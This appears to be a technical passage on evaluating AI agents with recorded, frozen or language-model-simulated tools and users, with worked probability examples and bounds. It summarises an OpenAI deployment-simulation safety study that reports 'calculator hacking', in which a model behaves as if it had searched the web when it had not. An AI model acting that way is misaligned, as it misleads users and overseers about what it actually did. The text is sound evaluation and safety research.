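*TimeWarp* has multiple versions of three websites, so an evaluator can see how much an agent's success depends on the version. Averaging over the versions wouldn't give a probability for the live web, though, because the designers chose them rather than sampling them from it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) instead fixes a seed for each of 1,800 tasks on ten artificial websites, so the same actions always get the same responses and the remaining variation comes from the model.

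### Calls that nobody recorded

A store built from one model's runs may lack the calls that another model makes. Guo and colleagues found that their store could supply a response to about 97% of calls from the four agents whose earlier runs had helped to fill it. For agents based on newer models, the figure was between 75.8% and 91.4%.

Even these figures depend on the store containing entries from similar runs, and a very large store can still lack the responses a new agent needs. An earlier version with 91.6% as many entries answered only about 35% of calls. The last 13,828 entries account for the improvement, probably because they came from similar agents working on the same tasks.

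The more calls a run makes, the more likely it is that at least one will miss, meaning it has no stored response. If each call has a 97% chance of a stored response, about 74% of ten-call runs will have one for every call. At 75.8% per call, only 6% will. These figures assume that misses are independent. Misses probably cluster in certain runs, so more runs would have none.

Statisticians know this difficulty from *off-policy evaluation*, which uses runs of one policy to estimate how well another would do. One of its tools is the policy ratio from the section on training, which requires *overlap*, meaning that any run possible under the new policy is also possible under the old one. Using a recording requires more than overlap, because some earlier run must actually have made the call. If the old model makes a particular search once in a million runs, the overlap condition holds, but a store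 built from 10,000 runs will almost certainly not contain that search.

Suppose a new model behaves like the first one but words 60% of its searches differently, and the recording holds page A for the old wording only. The stored response covers 40% of its searches. Together with the runs that don't search, these contribute

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.388

to the probability of "yes". The other 48% of its runs reach a call that nobody recorded. If nothing is known about what follows, the answer probability is somewhere between 0.388 and 0.868. An evaluator who drops the incomplete runs gets 0.746. One who serves an error message, after which the model says "yes" half the time, gets 0.628. These figures depend on the evaluator's choice, because the recording has no information about the new wording.

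Weighting the first model's stored runs by the policy ratio recovers the second model's live probability of 0.748, because those runs contain both pages in roughly the right proportions. Replaying stored responses loses these proportions when the store keeps only one response per call. If that response is page A, replay gives 0.82 for both models. But replay avoids the enormous ratios that make reweighting useless for long runs, and it can combine responses from different runs.

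With a fixed collection, a missing page is harder to notice because the retriever returns five documents for any query, even a query the makers didn't anticipate. An agent that searches in an unusual way may get five irrelevant documents when the live web had a useful page, and the software doesn't count this as a miss. *UniACE* describes a stricter case, in which each task gets its own small file extracted from a large database of linked facts. An agent can't follow a link that leads outside the file.

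Bosse and colleagues point out that agents will keep failing a task if the store lacks a page with key information, but the task becomes too easy if the store lacks misleading pages. They consider the second problem harder to prevent, because it is easier to predict the path to the right answer than the many paths to wrong ones. They tried to reduce both problems by saving pages from a wide range of searches, and they avoided using an agent for this so that agents that search the same way wouldn't have an advantage.

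Chen and colleagues checked whether their collection was too small by adding educational web pages until it had 9,771,311 documents, about 98 times as many as before. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the better retriever and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. The researchers take the better retriever's continued lead as support for the original size, but that lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7, and they repeated the full test with only two agents, both weak.

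Newer versions use document collections built independently of the questions. According to *CORE* (2026), *BrowseComp-Plus-CM* moves the questions to a version of the web collection ClimbMix with about 553 million documents. Its makers kept a question only if automatic checks, a separate agent and human reviewers could support every step of the reasoning from those documents. Another successor has 232 questions and uses a copy of the English Wikipedia from November 2023. These collections contain more of the irrelevant material that an agent would meet in practice, but the makers still selected questions whose answers were in the collection.

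### Repeated calls and similar calls

Averaging over recordings gives the right answer in the search example because the agent searches only once. Suppose instead that it sends the same query twice and answers only if both searches return the same page. If the live engine draws each result independently, the agent declines to answer with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A store with one response per call always returns the same page twice, so the agent never declines, whichever page the store holds. Averaging over many such stores therefore still gives a probability of 0 for declining.

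A cache lists one response per call and ignores the history, so unlike a rulebook, it can't give a different response when the agent repeats a call. A cache would be accurate for the engine with two indexes, which keeps the same index all day, but not for an engine that makes a new draw for each call. Storing the first and second responses separately would fix the example if somebody had recorded the call twice in one run.

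Retries after errors show the same effect. If a live service fails independently 20% of the time and the agent tries up to three times, it ends up without a response in 0.8% of cases. But 20% of recordings store an error, and with those all three attempts fail. The problem is worse with tools that change something. An agent might check an account balance, make a payment and check again. A cache that ignores the history returns the old balance, and the agent may conclude that the payment failed.

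A store that fills up during testing also makes the runs depend on each other. The first run to make a query gets a page from the live engine, and every later run with the same query gets that page. A hundred runs then cluster around a single value, either 0.82 or 0.26, as they did when the engine with two indexes answered them all on one day. The spread between the runs does not show that variation is missing.

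Exact matching can miss a stored response because two requests that mean the same thing may differ by one character. Looser matching avoids such misses. *Weblica* (2026) presents a web-agent training system that stores a browser's traffic. According to *MintAct* (2026), which draws on this system, fixed rules remove changing details such as timestamps and session numbers so that a later visit finds the stored response. This is harmless if the server would have ignored those details, but if a timestamp selects which day's prices to show, requests for different days will get the same prices.

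Loose matching between search queries can hide differences in the skill that the test should measure. Suppose a precise query returns page A 90% of the time and a vague one 50% of the time. An agent that otherwise behaves like the first model answers "yes" with probability 0.764 if it writes the precise query and 0.54 if it writes the vague one. If the store treats the queries as equivalent and returns page A for both, the probability is 0.82 either way.

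### Do comparisons survive?

Critics object that testing an agent in a frozen environment measures the wrong thing, because people will use the agent on the live web. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) argues that an agent can research only the material the benchmark's creators chose to collect. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) add that a frozen subset of the web no longer matches the live web in its contents or in how an agent interacts with it.

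Defenders can reply that evaluators often want to know which of two agents is better, and that the ranking may be correct even if both scores are wrong. In the search example, the second model is at least as likely as the first to answer "yes" with any engine, so no recording can reverse their order. However, with a recording that holds page A, both models have the same probability of answering "yes".

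The ranking is less reliable if each model does better on a different page. A third model, for example, might always answer "yes" after page A and never after page B. Its probability of answering "yes" live would be 0.66, about the same as the first model's 0.652. It would lead by 0.90 to 0.82 on a recording with page A and trail by 0.10 to 0.26 on one with page B. An evaluator who had only one recording would report a clear winner, whichever page it contained.

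Such accidents matter less when there are many tasks. If 830 questions all resembled the search example and each had its own independently recorded page, these accidents would add a standard error of only about 0.009 to the average score. The average could then be close to the live average, even though the figure for each question is 0.82 or 0.26. This doesn't apply to errors that many questions share, such as those caused by a weak retriever or a store without news sites.

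The RetroSearch results support the defenders. Of the 55 pairs formed by eleven models, 49 had the same order on the live web and with frozen pages, five were reversed, and one became a tie. In the largest reversal, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.03 on the live web but trailed it by 0.07 with frozen pages. There were two runs on each of 89 tasks, so chance may explain part of this.

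BrowseComp-Plus shows that changing the retriever two agents share can change which one scores higher. With BM25, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.5 points more than Claude Opus 4, but with the better retriever it scored 7.5 points less. The first difference could be chance, but the second is too large. A claim that one of these agents is better at research therefore needs to specify the search tool.

Freezing the web is especially useful for forecasting tests because the live web contains the outcomes that agents are supposed to predict. *FutureSim* (2026) uses 7.36 million stored news articles and releases them by date as the simulated days pass. Its developers chose stored articles over commercial search services because they found problems with the services' date filters. Chai and colleagues instead keep the live web and use a language model to remove anything that is too recent or reveals the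 answer. On 61 questions, this filter lowered the scores of five agents by 25 to 37 points, which suggests how much the agents had relied on looking up answers. The researchers report that filtered scores correlate strongly with scores on questions whose outcomes were still unknown. This result supports filtering rather than frozen collections, and a filtered web can still change between two runs.

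The largest recent results come from FutureSearch's Bench to the Future 3, which has 2,386 questions and a frozen web collection. The company tested agents on it between June and August 2026. The score is based on the squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120 and GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, scored 0.135. Epoch AI also publishes these scores but takes them from FutureSearch, so they aren't independent confirmation.

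Models that search the same frozen web collection can still differ in what they learned in training. Opus 5's training data run to May 2026, and the questions date from late April and May. FutureSearch looked for signs that Opus 5 had learned the outcomes and found none. The model answered none of five questions about events in May 2026 correctly, and its lead was no larger on the earliest questions. But FutureSearch can't rule out that more recent knowledge of the news helped Opus 5 search the collection better than models with older training data.

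## Language models as stand-ins for tools and users

A recording has no response to a call that nobody made. Developers often fill such gaps with a plausible response written by a language model, and some use a model to replace the whole tool or the person the agent talks to. The probability of a generated response is correct, but only for the environment the model simulates. A language model can also score an observation from a real tool by computing how probable its text is, though that probability may be wrong.

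### Scoring real observations

In the τ²-bench test described in the first section, Oh and colleagues found that the agent's model and the model playing the customer gave the customer's messages very different scores. Kimi-K2.5 always played the customer, and the agent was either GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2.5 itself. The scores differ even when one model plays both roles, because only the customer's prompt describes what the customer wants. A separate model, prompted to predict the next message as an impartial observer, often came closer to the customer model's scores than the agent's model did.

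The gap has an exact meaning when the true probabilities are available. If p is the true distribution of an observation o and q is the scorer's, then

average of [ log p(o) − log q(o) ] = KL divergence of q from p

where the average is over observations drawn from p. It is zero only if the scorer gives every possible observation its true probability. The τ²-bench runs don't provide this average, because they used temperature 0. At that setting the customer's model always writes its most probable next token, so the messages were not drawn from the distribution that the scores describe.

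With a real search engine, nobody knows p, the engine's true distribution over results. A low score may mean that the page was improbable or that the scorer models the engine poorly. We can still compare two scorers on the same real observations, because log p is the same for both. The scorer that gives those observations the higher average log probability has the smaller divergence from p.

Scoring only the actions, without the observations, predicts failure poorly. Oh and colleagues also tried two other predictors, the average entropy of the agent's token choices and the confidence the agent stated when asked. The table compares all three, where 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect prediction.

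| Agent and domain | Tasks solved, % | Token probabilities | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9 | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7 | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7 | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5 | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Each row covers 114 tasks with one run per task. The best result for token probabilities, 0.645, is the least reliable, because Kimi-K2.5 failed only about four of the telecom tasks. With so few failures, a useless predictor would often score that well by luck.

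### The entropy of a run

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. It is the average of −log₂ of the probability of whatever happens, in bits. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, split the entropy of a run into a part for the actions and a part for the observations:

H(run) = Σ H(aᵢ | hᵢ) + Σ H(oᵢ | hᵢ, aᵢ)

where hᵢ is the history before action aᵢ. In the search example, the decision to search contributes 0.722 bits, the answer 0.636 and the engine's choice of page 0.705, for a total of 2.063.

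The agent's search decision and answer together have an entropy of 1.636 bits, which is more than the 1.358 bits left after dropping the engine's term. As Lin and colleagues point out, the histories on the right-hand side contain the observations, so the action terms measure the uncertainty of someone who has already read the page. The page makes the answer easier to predict, so someone who sees only the actions is more uncertain.

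The 1.358 bits measure how unpredictable the model's choices are to a reader who follows the whole run. This figure also depends on the engine, which determines how often the model has to answer after each page. If page A's probability falls from 0.7 to 0.2, the action terms rise to 1.459 bits although the model hasn't changed.

The full sum doesn't measure how likely the agent is to succeed. In the example, the agent is right 65.2% of the time if the correct answer is "yes" and 34.8% of the time if it is "no", but the entropy is 2.063 bits either way. Lin and colleagues note that high entropy can reflect a choice among several equally good actions, and that an agent with low entropy may be confidently wrong.

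Multiplying the agent's chances of success at each step can also give the wrong probability for the whole run. In an example from the same paper, two steps both succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so the product is 0.25, but the whole run succeeds with probability 0.5. On ALFWorld, the household tasks used in the section on training, dependence between steps made the true success rate 0.13 higher than the product after 20 steps.

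### Generating observations

A language model can also write the observations. ZeroSearch uses one to simulate search results during training, StableToolBench uses one to simulate APIs that have stopped working, and τ²-bench uses one to simulate customers. An evaluator who has the weights of both the agent and the simulator can compute both factors of the trajectory probability, because each is a product of token probabilities.

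Suppose the simulator returns page A with probability 0.9, while the real engine returns it with probability 0.7. The run "search, A, yes" then has probability exactly 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.648 with the simulator, but 0.72 × 0.7 = 0.504 with the real engine. The answer probability of "yes" is 0.764 with the simulator and 0.652 with the real engine.

An evaluator who knows the environment factor can use several earlier methods. They can compare the probabilities of different runs, as the fallback phase of Reliable Consensus Sampling requires. They can also use importance sampling, which a live engine doesn't allow, to study rare responses such as a malicious page. But the weights then reflect how often the simulator would write such a page, which may have little to do with how often the web contains one.

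The calculation is simple only if the simulator writes its response directly. If it reasons first, the probability of the response is a sum over all the reasoning it could have produced. If it calls tools of its own, it is an agent in an unknown environment, and the probability of its response raises the same problem as the original agent's answer.

The agent's own model can also act as the simulator. *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents* (Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2025) presents DyMo, a method that trains a model both to call tools and to predict the results. They tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether models write correct tool calls, and scored only whether the model correctly predicted a pass or an error. It was right 93.6% of the time, whereas always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 71% of the time.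 When it predicted the rarer outcome, it was right 90.0% of the time, and it correctly predicted 87.7% of the cases where that outcome occurred. Predicting which of two outcomes a single call will have is much easier than predicting the text of a web page.

The predictions were good enough to help choose between calls. The researchers had a further-trained version of the model write 64 candidate calls and submit the one it predicted was most likely to pass. This raised its average score across categories from 85.8% to 90.7% without trying any of the other candidates in the real environment. The selection also changes the policy factor, because the probability of submitting a call is no longer the probability of writing it in a single attempt.

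### How far a wrong simulator can move the answer

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If an engine returns page A with probability 0.7 and page B otherwise, and a simulator returns page A with probability 0.9 and page B otherwise, the distance is 0.2.

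Let d be the largest distance between the real and simulated responses to any call, after any history, and let T be the largest number of tool calls in a run. For any answer,

| simulated answer probability − real answer probability | ≤ T × d

We can prove this by replacing the real tool with the simulator one call at a time. Let Pₖ be the probability of "yes" when the first k calls go to the real tool and all later calls go to the simulator. Then P_T is the probability with the real tool, and P₀ is the probability with the simulator. The setups for Pₖ and Pₖ₋₁ differ only in whether the real tool or the simulator responds to call k. Given the history up to that call, each possible response leads to "yes" with some probability between 0 and 1. Changing the distribution of responses by a distance of at most d changes the average of these probabilities by at most d. Going from P_T to P₀ takes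 T such changes, so the two differ by at most T × d.

A run that ends before call k is unaffected by the k-th replacement, so the average number of calls in a real run can take the place of T. In the search example, T × d is 0.2. The agent searches in 80% of its runs, so the better bound is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The actual error is 0.112, which is smaller because switching from page B to page A raises the probability of "yes" by only 0.7:

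0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.112

For some agents, the error is almost as large as the bound. Suppose one in a thousand of the simulator's responses contains an obvious placeholder, such as a made-up web address, which the real tool never returns. An agent makes 100 calls and answers "yes" unless it notices a placeholder. It always answers "yes" with the real tool, but only 90.5% of the time with the simulator. The error is therefore 0.095, compared with a bound of 0.1.

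For long runs, the bound is useful only if d is very small. If d is 0.01 and the agent makes 100 calls, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. KL divergence, a stricter measure of closeness, gives a better bound. The agent is the same in the real and simulated worlds, so its policy factor cancels in the log ratio of a run's probabilities, leaving only the environment's terms. The KL divergence between whole runs is therefore the sum of the average divergences of the calls. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. If each of 100 calls has a divergence of 0.0002, the error is at most 0.1. The first bound would still be 1, because that divergence guarantees only that d is at most 0.01. The new bound grows with the square root of the number of calls, but it is infinite if the simulator gives zero probability to a response that the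 real tool can return.

Neither bound helps much with rare harms. The safe model in the section on consensus sampling found a malicious page in one run in a million. A simulator that never produces this page could be within 10⁻⁶ of the real web in total variation distance. An evaluator using this simulator would estimate the risk as zero instead of 3 × 10⁻⁷.

### Comparing simulated runs with real ones

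Evaluators can rarely compute the distance d for a real tool, but they can run the same agent with the real tool and with the simulated one, then compare how often some outcome occurs.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI cut real ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then estimated how often the model would misbehave in each of 20 ways. After the model's release, the researchers compared these estimates with real conversations. OpenAI has started using the method before releases alongside its other safety checks, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

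When the frequency of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

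To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and conversations were the same in both settings, any difference beyond sampling noise had to come from the simulated environment. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the software that serves real users. They have since fixed this. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the error came from unrealistic tool responses.

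They studied tool responses directly with about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very harms the test is supposed to predict, so GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. It could draw on up to four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical call could get the same response as before
- a copy of the code from the time of the run, in a container where it could execute commands
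- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other runs
- read-only access to network services

A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same run in random order and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

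If the best possible judge picks the simulated version with probability f, the total variation distance between the real and simulated versions is at most 1 − 2f. With f = 0.495, this bound would be 0.01. But GPT-5.4 is not the best possible judge, as the test's design suggests. GPT-5.4 acted in the real runs and GPT-5.5 in the simulated ones, so a perfect judge could also have used any difference between the two models' behavior. The researchers also revised the simulator's and judge's prompts over eight rounds, partly to make the simulator better at fooling this judge.

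Even a perfect judge can look uncertain when the simulator's error matters. In the search example, suppose the judge sees one page from the real engine and one from the simulator that favours page A. The pages are the same 66% of the time, and the judge can then only guess. Overall, it picks the simulated page as the real one 40% of the time, even though this simulator shifts the probability of "yes" by more than 11 percentage points.

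A second test is more informative about answer probabilities. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding runs with simulated tools, it misbehaved in each category about as often as in the real runs. That supports using the simulator for these categories and this model. A different model may make different tool calls, and Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path.

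The aids reintroduce the stored responses, sandbox and live services from the last three sections. They make the simulation more realistic but its probabilities harder to compute. A response may now depend on a program's output or the current state of a network service, so the simulator's token probabilities no longer cover everything that could have varied.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

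A model that learns from records of actions and observations can predict those records perfectly and still be a bad simulator. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. In the records, an expert who knows where the prize is opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. A model trained on these records will choose a box at random and then predict with certainty that it contains the prize, although the true probability is one half.

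Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence about the location of the prize because the expert knew the location. The model's own choice is not, because the model didn't know. They write the correct probability with Judea Pearl's do-operator, which marks an action as set from outside rather than observed:

P(prize | box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) = 0.5

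An environment factor needs the second kind of probability, since it describes how the world responds to whatever the agent does.

The same thing can happen with the two-index search engine from the first section, which returns page A on 70% of days and page B on the rest. Suppose the people in the training records know which index is in use, and they always search on page-A days but only a third of the time on page-B days. In the records, page A then follows 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5% of searches. A simulator that learns this figure perfectly will return page A too often for an agent that doesn't know which index is in use, and training on more records of the same kind won't correct the error. The agent's probability of answering "yes" is 0.75 in the simulation and 0.652 with the real engine.

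Simulated customers can have this fault too. If human staff offer refunds only to customers who seem to want them, the records will show customers accepting most offers. A simulated customer trained on those records may accept too readily when an agent offers everyone a refund.

Self-delusion can also affect how an agent acts. Ortega and colleagues give an example with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model imitating the expert starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, its confidence in machine 3 rises to 33%, because the expert usually plays the best machine. If it learns only from the result, its confidence falls to 8%. Ortega and colleagues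 show three sample games for each method. The model mostly repeated a wrong machine in two games with the first method, and found the best machine in all three with the second.

This doesn't make the policy factor wrong, because it describes what the model does, whether or not its actions are justified. The error comes from also using the same model for the probabilities of the observations.

Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. For example, if the day's index is visible on the results page, one search is enough to correct a wrong belief about it. There is no effect if the expert had no hidden knowledge.

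To train a simulator without this fault, developers can collect real responses to the agent's own calls. An agent that doesn't know the index searches equally often on both kinds of day, so 70% of its searches return page A, and a simulator trained on those searches learns the right figure. Guo and colleagues do this in the reinforcement learning stage of DyMo, where they train the model on the real results of its own calls. Correcting the agent's choice of actions is harder, because an expert has to say what they would have done in situations the agent reached. Ortega and colleagues describe learning this from recordings alone as an open problem, since a recording stops being useful as soon as the agent does something the expert didn't do.
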